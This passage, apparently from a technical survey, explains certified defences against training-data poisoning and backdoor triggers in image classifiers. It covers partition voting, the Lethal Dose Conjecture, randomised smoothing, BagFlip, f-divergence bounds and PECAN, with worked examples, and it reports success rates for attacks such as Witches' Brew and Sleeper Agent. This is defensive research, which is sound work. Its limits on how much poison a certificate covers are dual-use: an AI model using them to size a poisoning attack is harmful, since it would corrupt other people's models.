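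The gains are modest. On CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and d = 32, the share of images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 70%. At 20 changes, close to the ceiling of 25, the share rose only from 19.4% to 19.9%. The largest improvement on any of the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points. With d = 32, the defender trains 32 times as many models, 1,600 instead of 50.

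*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the voting instead. Each base model scores every label, but a plurality vote uses only the label it scores highest. In a run-off, the first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

Imagine 50 models of which 20 vote "cat", 14 vote "dog" and 16 split evenly between four other animals. Under DPA the gap is 6 and the radius 3. If 12 of those 16 models score "cat" above "dog", the second round ends 32 to 18, which is enough for a radius of 7. The proof is harder than DPA's because the attacker has more ways to win. Besides moving votes from "cat" to "dog", the attacker could push two labels past "cat" in the first round, or replace "dog" with an opponent that does better against "cat" in the second. Rezaei and colleagues bound the cost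 of each route and use the cheapest as the radius. (In the example, the other routes cost more than seven changes as long as no other animal does better than "dog" against "cat".)

Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB. In some settings, DPA with a run-off beat plain Finite Aggregation with about one thirty-second of the training compute. The abstract also reports gains of 12% to 27% over the best earlier method, but these come from an ensemble with extra training to improve its base models. Most of the gain came from the better base models, and the run-off added at most 3.7 points within that ensemble.

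*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a collective certificate. It computes how many predictions one poisoned training set can change at once by solving an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. It also replaces bagging's random draws with a hash function, which limits how many models can train on any one example. The benefit of a collective certificate depends on the attacker's budget. For a single insertion or deletion, Wang and colleagues could compare the collective certificate directly with the per-image count. With DPA on CIFAR-10 at k = 50, it guaranteed 68.8% accuracy instead of 67.9%, and on MNIST there was no difference. The gap may be wider for larger attacks, but their computation becomes too slow to check.

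### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Even with all these refinements, the certified radius on CIFAR-10 remains small, and it may be that no defence can do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the best learning algorithm needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

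More exactly, for a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible algorithm predicts the input's most likely label with probability at least τ. (An algorithm that always outputs "dog", whatever its training data, is not plausible.) Then for every plausible algorithm and every N, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the algorithm no better than random guessing on that input. The attacker needs to insert and remove at most Θ(N/n) examples on average, where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

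Intuitively, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples to learn the task can then no longer rely on all n being clean.

Wang and colleagues support this with an argument about two possible worlds, in which the same input has different correct labels. The total variation distance between the data in the two worlds, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make N examples from one world look exactly like N examples from the other by changing δN of them on average. If δ is 0.001, the learner needs roughly 1,000 or more clean examples, while an attack on 60,000 examples takes about 60 changes. After the attack, no algorithm can tell which world the data came from,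 so it must mislabel the input in one of them.

This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because a task may need many more clean examples than 1/δ. Wang and colleagues present proofs for three idealised tasks:

- There is exactly one kind of input for each of k labels, so the learner only has to match names to groups. It needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker must poison about N/k.
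- There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise the label of each. The numbers are m and N/m.
- Each class forms a round cloud of points, and the learner has to work out which cloud's centre is nearest to the input.

For the clouds, Wang and colleagues show only that the learner needs at least a certain number of clean examples. That number isn't enough when two centres are almost equally near, because averaging out the noise takes many more examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes only the results for the matching and memorising tasks as rigorously proven.

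Noisy labels can make the conjecture too pessimistic. Suppose a million training examples all show the same input, and each has a 51% chance of carrying the right one of two labels. The majority label among about 1,100 clean examples is right 75% of the time, so the conjecture implies a lethal dose of around 900. But the right label leads by about 20,000 across the full million, so an attacker who can only add falsely labelled examples needs about that many to overturn it. The discrepancy grows as the labels get closer to an even split, so no single constant factor can hold for all tasks. The conjecture is more convincing for tasks such as reading digits, where the labels are rarely in doubt.

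If it holds, DPA is close to the best possible. A defender who gives each base model n examples has N/n models. If the winner leads by a fixed share of the vote, say 60%, the radius is 0.3 × N/n. A better way of combining votes would improve on that by at most a constant factor, so the way to a larger radius would be to find base models that need fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's base models with stronger data augmentation, which adds randomly distorted copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, models trained this way did as well as the old ones on half the data, so the defender could use twice as many parts. The number of poisoned examples DPA could withstand roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy, and on GTSRB it more than tripled. That is a much bigger gain than Finite Aggregation achieved by training 32 times as many models.

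Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample, a nearest-neighbour defence that labels an image by comparing it with similar training images. It had tolerated far more poison than DPA when the defender could accept low accuracy. This advantage came from the hand-designed image features it used to measure similarity, which make learning from a few examples easier, and not from a better way of resisting poison. When the researchers gave DPA's base models the same features, DPA became about as robust.

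The conjecture also implies that, for a fixed task, the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the training set. With ten times as much data, a defence could tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples, but DPA would have to train ten times as many models to certify this, which becomes a serious obstacle for language models. Because n varies between inputs, the lethal dose is smaller for a digit that is easily confused with others than for a clear 1.

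These limits concern an attacker who targets one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that an attacker who wants errors on many inputs may need different poison for each, so the conjecture can overestimate such attacks. Backdoor attacks differ from both, because a single trigger is meant to work on many inputs. The conjecture also leaves the size of the constant factor open, so a defender cannot use it to work out whether the median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 could become 20 or 200.

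## Adding noise to the training data and voting

Splitting the training data tolerates any change to a limited number of examples. Adding random noise instead tolerates changes to every training image, as long as they are small in total. The defender makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. If the noise is strong enough to mask the trigger, the trigger can change only a limited share of the votes.

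### Smoothing a single image

Researchers first developed this method, randomised smoothing, against evasion attacks. Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The defender makes many copies of an image x and adds independent random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and its standard deviation σ sets its strength. An ordinary classifier then labels each copy, and the smoothed prediction is the most frequent label.

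Suppose "cat" gets a share p_A of the vote over all possible noisy copies. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. But the old and new clouds overlap, and the classifier gives the same answer to a noisy copy whichever cloud it came from. This limits how much of the vote "cat" can lose.

To find the largest possible loss, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst classifier consistent with p_A. They identify it using an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. This classifier answers "cat" for exactly those noisy copies that become rarest, relative to before, when the cloud moves. With Gaussian noise, these are all the copies on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so only a copy's position along δ matters.

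The calculation then needs a single bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖, the ℓ₂ size of δ, leaves "cat" with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

If there are only two labels, "cat" still wins as long as this is more than one half, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. If there are more labels, the runner-up's share p_B can rise in the same way, and the two shares meet at

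certified radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is the largest radius one can certify from the vote shares alone. For any larger δ, some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using noise of σ = 0.25. At a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1 and certified 12%. Stronger noise extends the radius but hides more of the image, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% between these two settings. (A radius of 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps on a scale of 255.)

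Each ImageNet certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds, because one trained model could classify all of them. A defence against poisoning has to add the noise to the training data, so each new draw of noise requires another training run.

### Random label flips

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the smoothed function can be the whole process of training a model and using it on one input, not just a trained classifier. They demonstrated this for an attacker who can change only labels. The noise flips each training label with probability q, and the prediction is the label that most of the resulting models would give.

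With two labels and a winning share of p, the prediction is safe against r flipped labels if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

This makes sampling almost useless. Suppose that q = 0.12 and that 1,000 models, each trained on its own randomly flipped labels, all agree. As before, their agreement only establishes that the winning label's share is at least 0.993, and the formula then certifies a single flip. Certifying 100 flips would require a losing share below about 10⁻¹³², which no realistic number of models could establish. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter version of the formula, but it only roughly doubles the number of certified flips.

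Using a simple linear classifier, fitted by least squares to fixed image features, makes sampling unnecessary. Its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, written as 0 or 1, and the weights do not depend on the labels. Randomly flipping the labels therefore turns the score into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of one half. It can establish that this probability is extremely small without training any extra models, and the resulting certificate is deterministic.

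On the dog-and-fish images, an attacker could change an undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels. The smoothed classifier certified its predictions on 81.3% of test images against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10 it certified half the test images against 175 flips, which Levine and Feizi later raised to 392. Smoothing reduced accuracy moderately on the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, from 99.1% for the undefended classifier to 94.5%.

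Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because it holds the training images fixed and the weights in the sum depend on all of them. They suggest that their defence does cover these attacks, since altering an image until it no longer fits its label resembles altering the label.

### A model for every noisy training set

Weber and colleagues' RAB handles altered images by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of the labels:

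1. Add independent noise to every pixel of every training image, and leave the labels alone.
2. Train a model on the noisy images.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh noise until there are N models.
4. Classify each input by a majority vote of the N models.

Models trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues add noise to the test image too. The defender generates a fixed noise pattern for each model from a hash of the model file, so the pattern counts as part of the model and the proof still holds. Adding this noise roughly quadrupled certified accuracy on ImageNette at small radii.

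The proof treats the whole training set as one list containing every pixel of every image. If the attacker adds patterns δ₁, …, δ_r to r images, the list moves by a distance of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²). The theorem for single images also applies to this list, so the prediction cannot change if the distance is below σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Weber and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma by treating it as a detection problem. In this problem, a statistician sees one noisy training set and has to decide whether it contains the triggers. If a training algorithm's models tend to output "stop" without the triggers and "speed limit" with them, the statistician could decide by training a model and checking its output. The lemma gives the highest detection rate that any method can achieve at a given false-alarm rate, so this method cannot exceed it.

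For example, suppose σ = 0.5, the triggers have a total size of 1, and only 0.7% of models answer "speed limit" when the triggers are absent. This 0.7% is the false-alarm rate, and at that rate the best possible test detects the triggers 32% of the time. So at most 32% of models can answer "speed limit" when the triggers are present, and "stop" keeps at least 68% of the vote.

When the attacker adds the same pattern δ to all r images, the total distance is √r × ‖δ‖, so the condition becomes

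‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The noise doesn't change the labels, so false labels can still do damage. Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate covers labels but not pixels. Weber and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work and expect it to require substantial changes to both.

### How small the trigger has to be

The number of models limits the radius that RAB can certify. With 1,000 unanimous models and α = 0.001, the defender can take p_A = 0.993 and p_B = 0.007. At σ = 0.5, the noise that Weber and colleagues use for MNIST, this gives a total radius of 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23.

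On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white in one training image is a change of size 1, which the certificate can cover. Doing the same in two images is a change of size √2 ≈ 1.41, which is too large. The certificate therefore cannot cover the single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger if the attacker adds it to two or more images.

Training more models raises the largest change that can be certified, but very slowly. The table shows how many models would have to vote unanimously for the certificate to cover a pixel flipped from black to white, still with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

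| Images with the flipped pixel | Total size | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | about 300 |
| 2 | 1.41 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | 1.73 | about 26,000 |
| 4 | 2.00 | about 218,000 |
| 9 | 3.00 | about 7 billion |

The defender could use stronger noise instead, but covering the pixel in 100 images with 1,000 models would require σ above 4. That standard deviation is more than four times the range from black to white, so the models would have little to learn from and would be unlikely to vote unanimously.

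Fainter triggers fit more easily. With a trigger of size 0.1, the ceiling of 1.23 allows up to 151 poisoned images.

### RAB in experiments

Weber and colleagues tested RAB with triggers of this size, 0.1. The one-pixel trigger changes a single pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. A trigger of the same size spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit changes each pixel by 0.0036, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale that ordinary image files use.

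The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the training images for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and on 1% for ImageNette. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning images, not the pretrained weights. The results below are for the one-pixel trigger. The last three columns count only triggered images that had fooled an undefended model.

| Data | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, RAB | RAB correct | RAB certified | Best filter correct |
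|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 47.8% |

The three filters remove suspicious training images but offer no certificate. The best filter beat RAB's measured accuracy on two of the three datasets. RAB's results for four-pixel and blended triggers were similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy of 23% to 24%, but on ImageNette its certified accuracy fell to 9.2% for the blended trigger.

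It is unclear how many poisoned images these certificates cover. The published algorithm divides the radius by √r, where r is the number of poisoned images, before comparing it with the trigger. But Weber and colleagues define certified accuracy by comparing the undivided radius with the size of one trigger, which is correct only if the attacker poisons a single image. They do not give r for these results. On CIFAR-10 they used σ = 0.2, which lowers the largest possible radius to 0.49, so even a unanimous vote could cover this trigger in at most 24 of the 50 images.

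Triggers this faint may not work well in the first place. Weber and colleagues also tested triggers on models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. They report that on CIFAR-10, a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1 succeeded 14.1% of the time, while one of size 1 succeeded 95.7% of the time at a higher poisoning rate. On MNIST, the faint trigger succeeded 0.2% of the time. The private training may have weakened the attacks, but the comparison suggests that an attacker would often have little reason to use the triggers RAB can certify against.

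With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the defender doesn't need to sample, because Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate exactly how the noise affects the vote among the most similar training examples. On a spam dataset with 57 features per email, their method certified 36.4% of the emails on which a one-feature trigger had worked. On MNIST it certified only 0.8%, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise digits.

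### Noise in many dimensions

The formula for the radius contains σ but not the number of pixels, d, while the total size of the noise grows with d and is typically about σ√d. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out this mismatch and notes that even 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ in any number of dimensions. For RAB with σ = 0.5, the noise has a size of about 14 on one digit and about 108 on 60 digits together. The defender has to train the models on data with this much noise to certify a change of at most 1.23.

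Triggers that alter every pixel slightly, usually measured in ℓ∞, are harder still to certify against. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. If an attacker brightens every pixel by ε, the sum of the pixels rises by εd, but noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel gives that sum a standard deviation of only σ√d. Once ε is much larger than σ/√d, a classifier could detect the change from the sum alone. For a given σ, the result holds for any noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, so switching to another distribution of this kind would not help.

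For RAB, d is the total number of pixels in all the images that the attacker alters. A total radius of 1.23 covers a change of 0.044 to every pixel of one digit. The covered change per pixel falls to 0.0057 if the attacker alters 60 digits, and to 0.00018 if the attacker alters all 60,000.

Cohen and colleagues observe that a large image stays recognisable under stronger noise than a small one, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. The defender can therefore increase σ at higher resolution, but the trigger also grows. If an image goes from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, a sticker that covers the same part of a stop sign takes up 16 times as many pixels, and its ℓ₂ norm is four times as large. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of four, so by this reasoning σ and the certified radius can also grow by a factor of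 four, the same as the sticker's norm.

Another approach is to compress the image and add the noise to the compressed version. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) do this for test inputs. If a defender used this approach on training data and worked out the compression from the suspect images, the attacker could influence the compression before any noise was added.

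### Denoising with a diffusion model

Noise makes the training images harder to learn from, so *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) proposes removing most of it before training. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, cleans the images with an existing diffusion model (an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures), and trains on the result. The smoothing theorem still applies because the clean-up happens after the noise is added and so counts as part of the training algorithm. This assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the diffusion model.

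The attacker in this work makes small changes to up to 1% of the training images, keeping their correct labels, to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. The attacker cannot alter the test image itself, so the certificate does not cover adding a trigger to it, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A defender could run the same vote on an image that already carries a trigger, as Weber and colleagues do, but the guarantee would then cover only changes to the training data.

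To compute certificates, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, which took 15 seconds each, or 1.7 days in total on one graphics processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with the weakest noise to 58% with the strongest. Because the certified radius limits the combined change to all the training images, it is very small compared with actual attacks. Even if all 10,000 models trained with σ = 0.25 agreed, the radius at α = 0.001 would be 0.8. In their tests of real attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 500 images by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, which is a change of up to 3.48 per image, or 78 for all 500 together.

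The defence nevertheless stopped most of these attacks. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets, for attackers who know the victim's model.

| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) |
| Witches' Brew | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) |
| Sleeper Agent | 35% (92.4%) | 17% (86.1%) | 8% (73.0%) |

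Bullseye Polytope attacks a pretrained model during fine-tuning, and the other two attack models trained from scratch. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack, so its test images carry a trigger. All these figures come from experiments with at most a few models per attack, and none of them is certified.

The choice of norm mattered here too. When the attackers limited their changes in ℓ₂ instead of ℓ∞, noise of σ = 0.1 was often too weak. Witches' Brew still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. At σ = 0.25 the rates fell to 10% and 19.5%, but clean accuracy also fell to about 72%.

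Hong and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the lost accuracy. The first was to train briefly on the tampered images before switching to the denoised ones, which gained 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points in the cases where it helped. With this added stage the proof no longer applies, because the theorem requires the poisoned data to pass through the noise before reaching the model. They argue that the guarantee survives because the theorem allows any training method, but it allows this only after the noise has been added. The second way was to start from a model pretrained on a separate image collection, ImageNet-21k. The proof still applies if that collection is clean, and they report that pretraining raised accuracy by 6.5 to 13.2 points in many cases with σ above 0.1. They also describe combining the two methods, but then the proof would again not apply.

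The attacks failed even at sizes where Hong and colleagues could certify nothing. They suggest that existing attacks may be much weaker than the best possible ones, or that the certificate may be too pessimistic. If the certificate is too pessimistic, a better analysis of the votes won't be enough to fix it, because Weber and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot support a larger radius. The worst case in that proof is an algorithm that sorts noisy training sets by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Real training is unlikely to behave like that, but a proof can only exclude it by using facts about how the model learns.

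## Bounding the poison and the trigger together

The guarantees from partition voting and RAB cover only changes to the training data. For a joint guarantee, the defender must work out how many votes an attacker could gain by changing the training data and the test image together.

### Random samples with flipped pixels

Bagging keeps poison out of most training samples, but it gives no protection against a trigger on the test image, which every model sees. Noise can mask that trigger, but RAB's noise also has to mask every poisoned training image at once. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, in *BagFlip* (2022), combined bagging with noise:

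1. Draw k training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Go through the features of each drawn example and, with a fixed probability, change each one to another value chosen at random. If the attacker may alter labels, treat the labels in the same way.
3. Add the same kind of noise to the test input.
4. Train a model on the noisy sample and use it to classify the noisy test input.
5. Repeat with fresh draws and take a majority vote.

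The trigger budget limits how many features the attacker can change in each example, so it is an ℓ₀ bound. The method requires features with a limited set of values, so it first rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a fixed number of levels.

The proof depends on how much more or less common each noisy outcome becomes under attack. Suppose every pixel is black or white, the noise flips each pixel with probability 0.2, and the trigger changes one pixel of the test image. That pixel has its clean colour in 80% of the noisy copies without the trigger, but in only 20% with it. The trigger therefore makes copies with the clean colour a quarter as common and copies with the opposite colour four times as common. These factors are likelihood ratios.

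If there are two labels and "stop" wins 95% of the vote on the clean image, the other label has 5%. At worst, the trigger makes every copy that votes for the other label four times as common, so that label's share grows to 20% and "stop" keeps 80%. The certificate would fail if "stop" had started with 87.5% or less, because four times 12.5% is half the vote.

Now suppose the attacker has also changed one pixel in each of 60 training images out of 60,000, and each model trains on a sample of 100. About 90% of the samples contain none of the 60. Another 9% contain exactly one, which gives the attacker two altered pixels, counting the trigger, and a likelihood ratio of up to 16. Few noisy outcomes have a ratio that high, so "stop" still keeps at least 75% of the vote, a bound only about five percentage points lower than without the poison. Most of the loss comes from the trigger, which is on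 the test image and so isn't affected by sampling the training set.

For larger triggers, Zhang and colleagues group the outcomes by the number of poisoned examples in the sample and by how closely the noisy features match the clean and the altered data. The outcomes in each group have the same likelihood ratio, which makes an otherwise infeasible calculation possible, though still slow. On MNIST, the exact table of certified radii takes 85 hours to compute. Ignoring samples with an improbably large number of poisoned examples cuts this to two hours but weakens the bound slightly. Training the 1,000 models takes about 16 hours on one graphics processor. FeatFlip, an earlier defence that flips features without sampling, would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory to compute its table for MNIST.

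The table shows certified accuracy on two-class tasks with a one-pixel trigger, when BagFlip flips features with probability 0.3. In the rows without poison, the certificate covers only the trigger.

| Task | Poisoned training images | RAB | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | none | 74.4% | 98.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 1.5% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 3% | 0% | 91.9% |
| Aeroplanes and birds | none | 0% | 41.0% |
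| Aeroplanes and birds | 0.1% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 0.2% | 0% | 29.2% |

BagFlip certifies far more than RAB on both tasks, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. But the tasks are easy and the trigger is very small. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and on EMBER, a malware detection dataset with 600,000 training examples, BagFlip's certified radius is close to zero. Models can still learn MNIST digits when the noise flips 20% of the pixels, but on CIFAR-10 and EMBER Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the noise to 5%, which is too little to mask much.

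The guarantee depends on how much the attacker can alter each image, as well as on how many images are poisoned. In tests on MNIST with 1% of the training images poisoned and no trigger on the test image, BagFlip certified 46.2% of test images if the attacker could change one pixel per training image. Plain bagging with samples of the same size certified none. But plain bagging did better when the attacker could change eight or more pixels, because BagFlip's noise no longer masked much of the change and still made learning harder. A 4 × 4 patch, a common trigger in experiments, covers 16 pixels and so falls in the range where plain bagging did better.

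### Gaussian noise and smaller samples

BagFlip's calculation is practical because random flips produce a manageable number of likelihood ratios. Gaussian noise is better suited to triggers measured in ℓ₂, but it makes the ratio vary continuously. There are also nᵏ ways to draw k examples from n, so sorting the outcomes by ratio is impractical. Rose and Oprea instead bound how much the attack can change the distribution of the noisy data.

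An f-divergence can measure how much an attack changes the distribution of the noisy sample and test input. Let Q be that distribution without an attack and P the distribution under attack. The f-divergence is the average, under Q, of f(P/Q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the attack changes nothing, P/Q is always 1 and the divergence is zero. Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, which here limits how much the attack can change any label's share of the vote.

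The defender can calculate a divergence separately for samples with no poisoned examples, one, two and so on, and average the results. Write ε_f for the largest ℓ₂ change to a training image, ε_te for the largest ℓ₂ change to the test image and σ for the standard deviation of the noise. Then

divergence ≤ Σₛ (probability that a sample contains s poisoned examples) × δ(√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / σ),

where δ(r) is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are r standard deviations apart. For total variation, δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1.

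The expression under the square root adds up the changes, as RAB does, but s counts only the poisoned images in one sample, not those in the whole training set. For example, MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, has 13,007 training images. If the attacker poisons 2% of them, or 260, a sample of 100 contains about two poisoned images. With ε_f = ε_te = 1, the combined change is √3 ≈ 1.7. RAB trains every model on the whole training set, including all 260 poisoned images, so it has to cover a change of √261 ≈ 16.

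With σ = 1, averaging over all possible values of s gives a total variation of 0.59. The attacker might therefore gain up to 59 percentage points of the vote, which would overturn even a unanimous result. To get a tighter bound, Rose and Oprea use a family of f-divergences called hockey-stick divergences. For any chosen weight β ≥ 1, the corresponding divergence H satisfies

rival's share under attack ≤ β × (rival's share without the attack) + H.

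With β = 1, H is the total variation. Increasing β makes H smaller but multiplies the rival's original share by more, so it helps when that share is already low. In the example, β = 10 reduces H to about 0.18. A rival with 3% of the original vote could then reach at most 10 × 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.48, so the prediction is safe. The method uses whichever value of β gives the strongest certificate.

With budgets of 1 for both the training images and the trigger, this approach kept certified accuracy on MNIST-17 above 45% when 2% of the training images were altered. RAB's certified accuracy was zero when more than 0.5% were altered.

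Most of the advantage over plain bagging disappears at an ℓ₂ budget of 2, which allows the attacker to turn four pixels from black to white. In experiments on the full MNIST set without a trigger on the test image, certified radii at a budget of 1 were substantially larger than plain bagging's. At a budget of 2, they were almost the same as if the attacker could replace the images outright, which plain bagging already covers. The noise in these tests had σ = 0.5, so a change of size 2 moves an image by four standard deviations. The total variation at that distance is 0.95, so the noise hides almost none of the change, and each poisoned image in a sample does nearly as much damage as plain bagging assumes.

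The framework also allows different noise for features and labels. BagFlip treats a label as one more feature, so it can certify against false labels only if labels and features have the same number of possible values. It cannot do so for ten digit classes with black-and-white pixels, for example. Rose and Oprea can handle such cases, although label noise improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks. On MNIST-17, strong noise on both pixels and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% poisoned images, but these certificates again assume that the test image has no trigger.

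Their analysis gives the same radii as BagFlip's when applied to the same noise, but it also shows that those radii may be too small. BagFlip's proof allows for a learning algorithm that can identify exactly which training examples the random draw selected, even after the noise has altered them. Real training uses only the noisy examples, so the models may be more robust than the certificate shows.

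### Certifying each vote

Both of these methods train a thousand or more models on noisy data and estimate the vote shares by sampling. PECAN avoids the noise and the sampling by starting from partition voting, which limits how many base models the poison can corrupt. The trigger still reaches all of them at test time, so the defender checks each base model separately to see whether any trigger within the budget could change its vote. If the check cannot rule this out, the defender counts that model as abstaining.

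Suppose there are 100 base models. On a given input, 70 vote for the winner and pass the check, 10 vote for the runner-up and pass it, and 20 fail it. In the worst case, the trigger turns all 20 uncertified votes into votes for the runner-up, which then has 30. Each insertion or deletion in the training data can move one more vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 20 changes, both have 50, so the winner survives if the tie-breaking rule favours it. In general,

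certified radius = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where N₁ and N₂ are the certified votes for the winner and the runner-up, N₃ is the number of abstentions, and t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. Here that gives (70 − 10 − 20) / 2 = 20, or 19 if the runner-up wins ties.

If the 20 uncertified models had also voted for the winner, partition voting would have given a radius of 40 for the same votes. Protecting against the trigger as well halves the radius in this example. If N₁ is smaller than N₂ + N₃, there is no certificate, because the trigger might change the result even without poison.

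Zhang and colleagues choose the runner-up by counting all votes, certified or not. With three or more labels, this can overstate the radius, so a defender should check every rival. Suppose the winner has 50 certified votes, the runner-up has 15 uncertified ones and a third label has 12 certified ones. Their formula gives a radius of 17. But the trigger could switch the 15 uncertified votes to the third label, which would then need only 12 poisoned models to win, so the correct radius is 11. This problem can't arise in a two-class task such as malware detection.

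### Interval bounds for one neuron

PECAN works with any certificate against evasion attacks. Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to get such a certificate for a neural network. The defender replaces each input value with the range it could take under attack, then calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer.

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. It computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. On the clean input it outputs 0.3. If the trigger can change each input by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The extreme sums are

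- lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.2
- highest: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

Replacing the negative value with zero gives an output range of 0 to 0.8, which the defender passes to the next layer. An ℓ₀ trigger needs a different calculation at the first layer. If the attacker can set one of the two inputs to anything between 0 and 1, changing x₂ has the larger effect, and the sum could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5.

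At the last layer, each label has a range of possible scores. If the winning label's lowest score is above every other label's highest, no trigger within the budget can change the vote. If the ranges overlap, the vote may still be safe, because the ranges ignore how neurons' values depend on one another. Suppose a neuron's output a, which lies between 0 and 0.8, is used in two scores, 1 + a for "malware" and 0.5 + a for "harmless". Their ranges are 1 to 1.8 and 0.5 to 1.3. These overlap, so the check fails, even though "malware" is always ahead by 0.5.

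A defender can fix this case by calculating the range of the difference between the two scores. The same loss of information between hidden neurons is harder to avoid and grows with the network's depth. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues use for most of their experiments, combines interval bounds with tighter bounds that track some of these connections. They also train the base models with it, which makes the models easier to certify.

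### PECAN in experiments

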